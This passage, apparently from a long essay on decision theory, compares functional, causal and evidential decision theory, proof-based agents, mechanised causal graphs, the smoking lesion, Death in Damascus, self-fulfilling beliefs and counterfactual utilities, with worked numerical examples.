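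An intervention is supposed to prevent this by disconnecting the function's output from its definition. But the agent presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies the true output. It would then give probability 1 to the axioms and probability 0 to something they imply, which violates the laws of probability. Schwarz also asks whether supposing that the function returns a different act in this problem changes what it returns in others. If it does, an agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

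Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate these probabilities, and they present this as the main open question for their theory. MacDermott and colleagues consider the gap serious because, unlike with CDT, nobody can yet describe an experiment that would determine the probabilities, even in principle. The gap also means that the agent's valuation and predictions may not be separate, since writing $U$ outside the probability doesn't guarantee that the probability is independent of $U$.

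Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain act in this problem. This supposition is possible, so it doesn't lead to a contradiction. But it might bring back the original mistake, because the kind of agent that crosses an unclear road may be the kind that has heard the cars stop.

Schwarz also thinks that FDT gives bad advice. In one of his cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT tells him to have the child, although he already exists. A reader replied that if every father is certain to choose as his son does, the story needs an endless line of ancestors who each had a child for the same reason, which makes it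 incoherent. Schwarz answered that he meant only that the father probably made the same choice as the son. The story is then possible, and he sees no sense, even a statistical one, in which FDT agents do better in it than CDT agents.

Schwarz would rather get agents to cooperate by changing what they value. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, both serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A prisoner who minds her twin's years as much as her own counts two years for joint silence and ten in every other case, so silence is never worse for her. She can keep a causal model in which her choice has no effect on her twin's. A selfish FDT agent also stays silent, but it does so because of its dependence model. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which he accepts because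 he thinks such situations practically never arise.

### A copy hard-wired to one act

Proof-based agents can use a kind of intervention too. In a proposal called CounterfactuallyDoing, the agent proves things about a copy of itself that someone has hard-wired to take a particular act. The world's program takes an agent as its input, so one can ask what it pays to any agent one likes. For the five and the ten, the new agent is roughly this:

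```
Copy(c):  the agent's program, altered to take act c here

Agent:    search for proofs of
              "World(Copy(5)) = x, and World(Copy(10)) = y"
              where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
          if a proof turns up with x greater than y, take 5
          otherwise, take 10
```

The spurious proof no longer works. In the original problem, a proof that the ten yields nothing made the agent take the five, and the conditional about the ten was then true because its "if" part was false. Here the corresponding statement, that the world pays nothing to a copy that takes the ten, is false whichever bill the agent takes, so proving it wouldn't make it true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The proofs also don't depend on the agent's ranking. An agent that valued getting nothing at 7 could prove the same two payoffs, so the swap test no longer detects a difference.

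The copy is hard-wired only for the choice being considered. Suppose the agent must choose 5 or 10 twice and gets that amount only if its choices match. When it considers 5 for the first choice, it imagines a copy that picks 5 first and makes the second choice by its usual reasoning. The copy can prove that only another 5 gets it anything, so it picks 5 again. The agent can work out in the same way that starting with 10 leads to 10, if it searches long enough to follow the copy's search.

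A reader objected that this works but is basically CDT, since building the copy amounts to intervening on the act, and so it might fail on the harder problems that people had designed proof-based agents to handle. The author replied that one could probably use such copies with any decision theory, and that the aim was only to get an easy problem right.

Whether the agent behaves like CDT depends on how one writes the world's program. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the world runs whatever agent it receives twice, once to make the prediction and once to open the boxes. The hard-wired copy then appears in both places, and the agent can prove that taking one box yields 1,000,000 dollars and taking both yields 1,000. If the predictor instead has its own stored copy of the original agent, the substitution doesn't change that copy, and taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 dollars. Someone still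 has to find all the agent's copies, as with Nesov's idea of replacing the agent with an equivalent program.

The author concedes a cost when programs can read each other's code. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates only with programs that cooperate because it does. The agent considers cooperating by imagining a copy that always cooperates. The opponent would read the copy's code, see that it cooperates unconditionally, and defect. It would also defect against a copy that always defects. So the agent expects defection either way and defects, although two programs that reasoned about each other could both have cooperated. The method requires the agent to ignore the difference between reliably choosing an act and having committed to it in advance, and this opponent responds to that difference. (FairBot doesn't, since it cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate.)

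### Drawing the decision rule

In an ordinary causal graph, the agent's way of choosing is implicit in the probability of the act given its causes. MacDermott and colleagues use *mechanised* causal graphs, which add a node for each variable's mechanism. The mechanism determines how the variable responds to its direct causes, and the mechanism of an act is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the decision rule to the act, and another runs to the predictor's mechanism because the predictor studies how the agent chooses.

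Making the rule a separate node shows where the theories differ. An EDT agent conditions on the act, which is evidence about the rule and therefore about the prediction. A CDT agent sets the act, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act carries no information about the prediction. An FDT agent sets the rule, and the prediction changes with it.

The graphs also separate two features of FDT that are easy to run together. FDT is updateless, meaning that it chooses a whole rule without first conditioning on what the agent has observed. It also uses logical dependence, so that changing the agent's rule changes the rule of anyone running the same program. By combining these features with EDT and CDT, MacDermott and colleagues get six theories:

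| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT without the updateless feature | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem because its rule physically influences the predictor. Only the twin prisoner's dilemma requires logical dependence, since changing one program's rule has no physical effect on the other's. Updateless EDT also cooperates there, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT because it needs only ordinary probabilities that include the rule.

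In the road example, an agent that chooses a rule for when to cross doesn't have to work out why it would ever cross a road that looks unclear. It can score each rule from how often the road is safe and how often it looks clear when safe and when unsafe. Always crossing scores −67, as it did for the agent that hadn't looked, and never crossing scores 0. Crossing only when the road looks clear scores 0.285 × 10 − 0.007 × 100 = 2.15, the best available score.

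Drawing the rule also exposes a flaw in some versions of the transparent-box problem, where the prediction and the act depend on each other. The predictor puts the million in the box if she foresees that the agent will take one box, and the agent sees the result before acting. An agent that takes one box only when the million is missing would make every prediction wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the prediction depend on the rule, for instance on what the agent would do if it saw a full box.

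Each graph also has a mechanism for the utility variable. The drawings omit it because the analysis doesn't need it, but it matters for separation. If an agent picks its decision rule to suit its values, an arrow runs from this mechanism to the rule, and the rule leads to the act. A CDT agent sets the act, which cuts this path at its last arrow, and an FDT agent sets the rule, which cuts it at the first, so neither can take an act as a sign that its wants were well served. An EDT agent leaves the path open and has to rely on knowing enough about itself that the act adds no information. If a predictor looks directly at what the agent wants, there is also an arrow from the utility mechanism to the predictor's mechanism. Neither intervention removes this arrow, because it doesn't pass through the agent's choice.

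## Cases where the agent's values belong in its predictions

When a predictor looks directly at what an agent wants, the agent has to consider its own wants to predict the results of its actions well. Two agents with different wants should then expect different results from the same act, even if they know the same things about everything else. Strictly separating values from predictions seems to forbid this difference in what they expect.

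But a utility function has two roles. It supplies the numbers that the agent uses to score outcomes. That the agent has this utility function is also a fact about the world, like the agent's height, and the agent may be able to infer other things from it. Call this fact $W$. A fairer swap test keeps $W$ among the evidence and changes only the numbers used for scoring:

$$P_a(o;E,W,U)=P_a(o;E,W,U').$$

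We can ask whether a bystander who knew what the agent wanted, but wanted something else, would make the same predictions. If so, the agent is using its wants as evidence, or as a cause whose effects anyone could predict. If not, the agent is treating an outcome's appeal as a reason to expect it.

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion, which Demski compared with the troll's bridge, smoking is a sign of cancer but doesn't cause it. Yudkowsky replaces smoking with chewing gum, because smoking really does cause cancer and readers find it hard to suppose otherwise. In his version, a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and a tendency to chew gum, and gum gives some protection. These are the death rates:

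| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

(He also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for non-chewers, which no mixture of these figures could produce.)

Suppose that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene. Then about 85% of chewers and about 15% of non-chewers die of abscesses. An EDT agent that uses these figures avoids gum. A CDT agent gives the gene the same probability whichever act it considers, so it chews. Gum lowers its risk by 10 percentage points if it has the gene and by 3 if it doesn't.

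Eells's tickle defense is that a well-informed EDT agent would chew too. If the gene works by making people want gum, an agent that notices the craving already has evidence that it carries the gene. Suppose that 90% of people with the craving have the gene, whether or not they chew. An agent with the craving then has an 81% risk if it chews and a 90% risk if it doesn't. If only 5% of people without the craving have the gene, an agent without the craving has a risk of about 12% if it chews and 15% if it doesn't, so either agent should chew.

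The agent's craving for gum is evidence about its risk, so the prediction depends on what the agent wants. Once the craving is known, the predicted risk from chewing gum rises from 12% to 81%, and the predicted risk from not chewing rises too. A doctor who hated gum would give the same figures after hearing about the craving.

Excluding this evidence would do harm. A program might score outcomes with a liking for gum but have no belief about what it likes. Using the population figures, it would compare an 85% risk if it chews gum with a 15% risk if it doesn't, and avoid gum. Since it does have the craving, its risk would then be 90%, instead of the 81% it would face if it chewed. Its scores reflect the craving, but its probabilities treat the craving as uncertain and its choice as evidence of whether it has it.

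### Objections to the tickle defense

An agent may be unable to tell what it wants. Eells replied that it can still make a tentative decision, treat that decision as evidence and think again. This became known as the meta-tickle defense. Suppose a tentative decision is as informative about the gene as an ordinary person's act, and the final act then adds no further evidence. If the agent leans towards avoiding gum, the probability that it has the gene falls to 5%, and its risk is 12% with gum and 15% without, so it should switch to chewing. The probability that it has the gene then rises to 95%, and its risk becomes 85% with gum and 95% without, so it still decides to chew.

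In this example, the process settles after the agent changes its mind once. Yudkowsky objects that the process isn't guaranteed to settle in every case, and that the agent may have to sharply revise the probabilities it assigns to its own acts along the way.

The defense also requires the agent to know about every way the gene influences the act. If the gene also weakened people's resolve at the last moment, chewing would still give an agent evidence about whether it had the gene, even if the agent already knew its desires and its tentative decision.

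Eells concluded that his defense makes an EDT agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky notes that most decision theorists at the time thought two-boxing was rational, so they counted this in the defense's favor. It is a problem for one-boxers, who want an EDT agent to chew gum and take one box, but need a principled reason to apply the defense to the gum and not to the boxes.

In some cases, knowing one's own desires doesn't help. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a homeowner who has heard a rumor of termites, which would cost her 1,000,000 dollars. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and foresees how she would respond to a letter demanding 1,000 dollars. He sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. She receives the letter. An EDT agent in her position pays, because paying would mean that there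 are no termites.

Paying doesn't keep termites away. If 1% of houses have them, homeowners who would pay lose an average of 10,000 dollars to termites and 990 to the blackmailer, while those who would refuse lose only the 10,000. An EDT homeowner who knows exactly what she wants still concludes that paying would mean no termites and refusing would mean termites, because whether the predictor sent the letter depended on both her act and the termites. A bystander who conditioned on her act would expect the same, so her conclusion isn't wishful thinking. The paper objects that such a correlation is no reason to pay.

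### Death in Damascus

In the smoking lesion, an agent's wants are evidence about genes it had before it wanted anything. In other cases, someone else learns what the agent wants and responds to it. The best-known example is Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a version with dollar values. A traveler in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay 1 dollar to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at 1,000 dollars and survives only if she and Death are in different cities. Death chose a city yesterday by predicting where she would be, and he is never wrong.

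CDT holds Death's location fixed while comparing her acts. Let $p$ be her probability of staying. Because she knows that Death predicts her perfectly, $p$ is also her probability that he is in Damascus, so

$$V(\text{stay})=1000(1-p),\qquad V(\text{flee})=1000p-1.$$

If she is 90% sure that she will stay, staying scores 100 and fleeing scores 899. But if she becomes sure that she will flee, she expects Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better. Settling on either city gives her a reason to change her mind.

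Skyrms had modeled deliberation as a gradual process in which an agent's evaluation of its acts changes how likely it thinks it is to take them. Joyce and another philosopher, Frank Arntzenius, apply this model to Death in Damascus. Joyce argues that the traveler shouldn't act on the scores of 100 and 899, because they don't use all the information she has. She thinks of herself as rational, so finding that fleeing scores higher is evidence that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. She should revise $p$, recalculate the scores and repeat this until nothing changes, which happens when the two scores are equal, at $p=0.5005$.

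She must revise $p$ gradually. Suppose she raises $p$ by 0.0002 for every dollar by which staying scores higher, and lowers it at the same rate when fleeing scores higher. From 0.9 she moves to about 0.74, then 0.64, then 0.59, and approaches 0.5005. If she used 0.001 instead, she would alternate between 0.9 and 0.101 indefinitely.

Joyce says that the traveler may go to either city when she reaches 0.5005. Arntzenius thinks that CDT specifies only what she should believe at that point, not which act is rational. *Cheating Death in Damascus* finds Arntzenius's view unattractive, since decision theory is supposed to guide action. It also criticizes Joyce's answer, because his traveler sometimes pays a dollar to flee although she dies in either city. Tossing a coin doesn't help if Death can predict how it lands.

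The traveler's values affect her prediction of where Death is. If fleeing cost 200 dollars instead of 1, the scores would be equal at $p=0.6$, so disliking the fare more makes her more confident that Death is in Damascus. A bystander who knew how she deliberates could make the same prediction, because Death responds to what she will do, which depends partly on the fare. Since her values help cause Death's choice, she can treat them as evidence about it.

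The traveler also uses her own rule of choice to make predictions, like the student who reasoned her way out of studying. But she assigns the same probability to Death's location whichever act she considers, so supposing that she flees can't by itself make fleeing look safe. The student raised the chance that she knew the material only when she supposed that she skipped studying.

### Responding to a decision or to the reasons behind it

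When Nozick published Newcomb's problem, he challenged one-boxers to say how it differs from cases like the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky answers that they differ when agents can commit themselves in advance. A CDT agent that could bind itself to taking one box before the predictor examined it would do so, because that would cause the predictor to fill the box. In Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion, which uses gum instead of smoking, the agent would have no reason to bind itself to avoiding gum, because that wouldn't change its genes.

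He calls a problem *decision-determined* if the process that produces the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except what the agent decides in that problem. The process may respond to the decision before the agent makes it, as Newcomb's predictor does. In an *action-determined* problem, the process may respond only to acts that the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky argues that no agent can outdo a CDT agent on action-determined problems. To show what would do best on the wider class, he imagines Gloria, an agent who works out what happens to agents that make each decision and then makes the decision with the best result. She takes one box. (Decision-determined problems are close to the extensional problems in the work on proof-based agents.)

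In a decision-determined problem, the agent's wants affect the outcome only through the decision:

$$P(o\mid \text{decision},W)=P(o\mid \text{decision}).$$

In Newcomb's problem, a monk with no use for money and a banker will each find a million dollars if they take one box. A model that predicts outcomes from decisions therefore passes even the original swap test. The traveler in Damascus can use such a model too. If she decides to stay, she dies, and if she decides to flee, she dies a dollar poorer, however much she values the dollar. FDT predicts from decisions in this way and recommends staying. She needs to predict Death's location from her values only if she treats that location as independent of her decision, as CDT does.

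In some problems, the outcome depends on the agent's motives as well as its actions. Suppose an aunt leaves 10,000 dollars to a nephew if he visits her out of affection and nothing if he visits for the money, and she can always tell which it is. Two nephews who visit equally often but for these different reasons will get different amounts, so each should take his own motives into account in his predictions. A greedy nephew who predicts that visiting will get him the 10,000 dollars is wrong, and he can't make the prediction true by visiting more often. The swap test in its original form would fail the two nephews even if both predicted accurately, because their predictions would differ.

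Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem isn't decision-determined either. If the predictor foresees that someone will decide by tossing a coin, she leaves the box empty, even if the coin leads them to take only that box. Yudkowsky also imagines a predictor who leaves the box empty for anyone who follows a decision theory she hates. Everyone should then take both boxes, because the contents don't depend on which boxes anyone takes.

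Past results can mislead an agent about what determines an outcome. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month, but everyone who took B happened to have a gene that makes it work badly. The results seem to depend only on the choice of vaccine, although people without the gene would be ill for only a day after taking B. Likewise, if only greedy nephews had ever visited the aunt, an affectionate nephew might wrongly conclude that visiting never helps.

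The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker example shows that a decision can have effects before it is made, even without an implausibly powerful predictor. A man stranded in the desert promises to reward a driver once he gets home, but he is plainly self-interested and will have no reason to pay by then. The driver sees this and leaves him there. In Yudkowsky's version, the reward is 100 dollars and the rescue costs the driver 20, so an entirely selfish driver would rescue anyone who was going to pay.

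Yudkowsky argues that the driver needn't be a perfect judge. Suppose the man values his life at 1,000,000 dollars and the driver would rescue about half of those who won't pay. Being someone who will pay is then worthwhile if it raises his chance of rescue by more than about 0.00005. But a real driver also responds to things other than whether the man will pay. Some honest people blush, and some people sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. Yudkowsky therefore says the real-life case is only partly decision-determined. The man's wants can affect his chance of rescue in ways that his decision about paying doesn't capture, and his model should include those effects.

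Defenders of CDT can reply that the distinction doesn't tell anyone what to do once the boxes are in front of her. Joyce imagines Rachel, who takes both boxes and admits that she would be richer if she were the type who takes one. She wishes she had that type's options but doesn't think taking one box would give them to her. Yudkowsky answers that the type she envies consists of everyone who takes one box, for whatever reason, so she can join it just by taking one box. In the aunt's case, Rachel's reply would clearly be right, because a greedy nephew can't become affectionate by visiting. In Newcomb's problem, whether her reply is right depends on whether she may treat her own decision as open while the box's contents are settled, which is what CDT and its rivals dispute.

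### Beliefs that make themselves true

In the cases so far, the agent's values have affected its predictions because they are facts about the agent. When holding a belief affects whether it is true, the agent's values may also be a reason to hold one belief rather than another.

Suppose a singer's chance of a good performance depends on her confidence. If she gives herself a 10% chance, she is nervous and succeeds 10% of the time, but if she gives herself a 90% chance, she succeeds 90% of the time. Either belief is accurate once she holds it. AlexMennen (2018), in *When wishful thinking works*, credits Scott Garrabrant with the idea that one may then as well choose the accurate belief with the higher expected utility. His own example is a placebo that works even on people who know it is a placebo, provided they believe it will work. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*,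 defends a similar rule, that we should believe whatever would be best if true, and acknowledges that it looks like wishful thinking.

Let $f(p)$ be the singer's actual success rate when her confidence is $p$. An accurate belief is a fixed point, where $f(p)=p$. For example, let

$$f(p)=p-2(p-0.1)(p-0.5)(p-0.9).$$

This has fixed points at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If she starts with a confidence of 0.6, she succeeds 63% of the time. If she then raises her confidence to match, she succeeds slightly more often, and she eventually approaches 0.9. If she starts at 0.4, she drifts down to 0.1 in the same way. In both cases, her evidence ends up supporting the belief that her starting point led to.

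The singer resembles the student who assumed that whichever act she ranked first was certain to lead to a pass. But unlike the student's ranking, which didn't make her pass, the singer's confidence affects her performance.

AlexMennen considers the objection that an agent might do better with an inaccurate belief. With this $f$, the singer's success rate is 0.91 if she is completely certain she will succeed and 0.90 if her confidence is accurate. He replies that she can't choose a belief for that reason and really hold it. If she chooses certainty because she expects to succeed 91% of the time, then she really believes 0.91. Her success rate is then about 0.903, and if she expects that, it falls further towards 0.9. This is a good reply for an agent with a single set of beliefs that it can inspect, but it is weaker for a person who can deceive herself, or for a coach who tells the singer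 that she can't fail.

Choosing between 0.1 and 0.9 fails even the fairer swap test. If the singer wanted to fail, perhaps to get out of a contract, she could choose 0.1 on the same evidence about herself and the stage. But her values don't influence $f$, which describes what would happen at each level of confidence. A rival who wanted her to fail could accept the same $f$ and, once he knew which belief she had adopted, would predict the same success rate. It seems best to treat adopting the belief as an act. She can predict what follows from each belief without using her values, then use them to choose among the beliefs that would be accurate if she adopted them.

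This defense depends on getting $f$ right. If the singer succeeds only half the time when her confidence is 0.9, she is overconfident. Someone who hopes that confidence works is likely to overestimate how much it helps, which is wishful thinking about $f$. The agent also has to be able to adopt the belief. A patient may see that believing in the placebo would be convenient and still not believe in it.

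For some statements, no probability the agent assigns is accurate. If a statement is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 0.5, any probability below 0.5 is too low because the statement is true, and any other is too high because the statement is false. Let $f$ give the statement's chance of being true for each probability the agent might assign. If $f$ is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, where the assigned probability equals that chance. For discontinuous cases, AlexMennen suggests adding a small random error, unobservable to the agent, to its probability. An agent that aims for 0.5 then lands just below it half the time, so the statement is true half the time.

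He extends the idea to choice itself. Suppose an agent always acts as it believes it will act. Then any belief about its own acts is accurate, so choosing the belief with the highest expected utility amounts to choosing the best act. On this view, ordinary decisions are a special case of choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs.

### Valuing what would have happened otherwise

Some people care about what their act changed as well as how things turned out. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient who would have lived without treatment than to fail to save one who would have lived with it. Standard utilities depend only on the act and the actual outcome, so they can't distinguish a patient the treatment killed from one who would have died anyway. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) studies utilities that also depend on what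 would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Suppose a trial finds that 60% of patients survive with a treatment and 50% without it. Let $h$ be the share of patients whom the treatment harms, meaning that they would have lived without it but die with it. For survival to rise by 10 points, the treatment must save a share $0.1+h$. If a harm counts twice as much as a rescue, the net benefit of treatment is

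$$(0.1+h)-2h=0.1-h,$$

so the doctor should treat only if $h$ is below 10%. The trial doesn't reveal $h$, because nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment. Each of these populations would produce the same trial result:

| Group | No harm | 20% harmed | 40% harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Saved by treatment | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Harmed by treatment | 0% | 20% | 40% |
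| Die either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Net benefit, with harm counted double | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

A doctor who counts rescues and harms equally can ignore these differences, since the net benefit is then 0.1 in every column. The doctor who counts harm double needs a more detailed dependence model. Her values determine what she needs to estimate, but they don't make any particular estimate more likely to be correct. The first doctor could arrive at the same estimate of $h$ but wouldn't need it to make a decision.

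Evidence may not settle the answer. A doctor who is fond of the treatment can assume that it harms nobody, and no survival rate from the trial will show that she is wrong. Her later experience with patients won't either, because she sees only the result of the option she chose for each one. Her fondness for the treatment can therefore leak into her predictions, and the argument that evidence will correct such leakage doesn't apply.

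More detailed trial results can narrow the range. Suppose the patients fall into two equal groups. Treatment raises survival from 60% to 100% in the first group and lowers it from 40% to 20% in the second. The overall rates are still 50% without treatment and 60% with it, but treatment harms nobody in the first group and at least 20% of the second. At least 10% of all patients are therefore harmed, so the doctor shouldn't treat everyone, but she can treat just the first group.

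Critics object that such utilities lead to absurd choices. Koch and colleagues discuss an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, one with a 1/6 chance of death and the other with a 1/7 chance. Survival counts only if the other gun would have killed the player, and it counts half as much if the player chose the 1/7 gun. If the two outcomes are independent, the safer gun scores $0.5\times\frac{6}{42}=\frac{3}{42}$ and the more dangerous one scores $\frac{5}{42}$, so by this measure the player should choose the more dangerous gun.

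Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can make sense elsewhere. In their example, a judge can release a defendant, with an 83% chance of no rearrest, or require cash bail, with an 86% chance. If the outcomes under the two options are independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to do harm than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release. Koch and colleagues also prove that these utilities satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, as long as the preferences apply to complete descriptions of what would happen under each act. The same preferences can seem inconsistent if one looks only at what actually happens. The proof shows that the judge's values are coherent in this sense, but the judge still needs an estimate of how many people bail harms, and the estimate here depends on assuming independence.

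Limiting the utilities can avoid the need for such an estimate. Koch and Imai had shown earlier that *additive* counterfactual utilities, which are sums of terms that each depend on the result of only one act, are the largest class that needs only the separate survival rates. Counting harm double isn't additive, so a doctor who does this but refuses to rely on any $h$ that the data don't determine would have to change her values to suit the available evidence. Separation allows that change but doesn't require it.

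### Supposing an act and scoring a gamble

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* groups EDT and CDT as suppositional decision theories because they differ only in how they suppose an act. The rule for supposing an act produces $P_a$, and a second rule scores the resulting gamble, usually by its expected utility. If choosing either rule limited the choice of the other, the way an agent values gambles would constrain its dependence model, which would challenge the separation of values from predictions.

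The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the theorem assumes, among other things, that the state of the world is independent of the agent's act, and that the guarantee can fail in games where it isn't.

EDT can violate that assumption in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an EDT agent can look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, and the predictor takes this into account. If the agent looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, because its choice will no longer be evidence about the contents. It therefore expects 11,000 dollars if it looks, compared with 990,000 if it doesn't look and takes one box, so it would pay up to 979,000 dollars to avoid the free information. A CDT agent would take both boxes either way and be indifferent to looking. The philosopher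 Michael Nielsen proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximizes expected utility always values free information only if it evaluates its acts using one particular kind of causal supposition.

The guarantee can also fail because of how an agent scores gambles. Koch and colleagues recall an experiment in which most people preferred a certain 3,000 dollars to an 80% chance of 4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. With a fixed utility for money, expected utility can't produce both choices, because the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. A rule that scores a chance $p$ of winning $x$ dollars at $xp/(2-p)$ can:

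| Gamble | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,667 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 429 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 444 |

Suppose that an agent with this rule has a 25% chance of getting to choose between the first two gambles, and otherwise gets nothing. If it has to choose before learning whether its choice will count, it chooses the chance of 4,000, for an overall score of 444. If it learns this first, it will choose the certain 3,000, which scores 429 as judged now, so it would rather not find out before choosing. Nothing about the world depends on its act, so CDT and EDT use the same probabilities. If the agent could bind itself to its first plan, the information would do no harm.

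Good's guarantee therefore depends on how the agent supposes acts, how it scores gambles and whether it can stick to a plan. This doesn't imply that the rule for supposing acts determines the rule for scoring gambles, or the reverse. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that, given continuity and some technical conditions, an agent must rank gambles by expected utility if it treats the same remaining choices the same way whatever larger decision they belong to. This premise about consistency between decisions doesn't settle whether to use EDT or CDT.

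Death in Damascus seems to offer a more direct connection. Suppose the traveler can toss a coin that Death can't predict. When staying and fleeing have equal expected utility, any random mixture of them has the same expected utility, so tossing the coin is a stable choice. A different scoring rule might rank the mixture below both acts and leave her with no stable choice.

Whether a stable coin exists without expected utility depends on the details. If fleeing is free and Death is equally likely to be in either city, then staying, fleeing and tossing a fair coin each give her a 50% chance of survival. Any rule that depends only on the probabilities of outcomes scores them equally, so the fair coin is stable. Now suppose fleeing costs the 1-dollar fare and the rule $p/(2-p)$ is applied to her chance of doing at least as well as each possible result. Staying and fleeing each score about 332.83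 at the point where they are equal, but the matching coin scores about 332.74. She would therefore prefer not to toss it, by a margin of about 9 cents, and no other coin is stable either.

A scoring rule can therefore determine whether a given way of deliberating ends in a stable choice. It can also affect where Death goes, if he predicts the agent's choice from how she scores gambles. But a bystander who scored gambles differently could also work out where Death goes, using her scoring rule as a fact about her. Someone who rejects EDT because it leads agents to pay to avoid information is choosing a rule for supposing acts on the basis of the rule's results, as Yudkowsky recommended.
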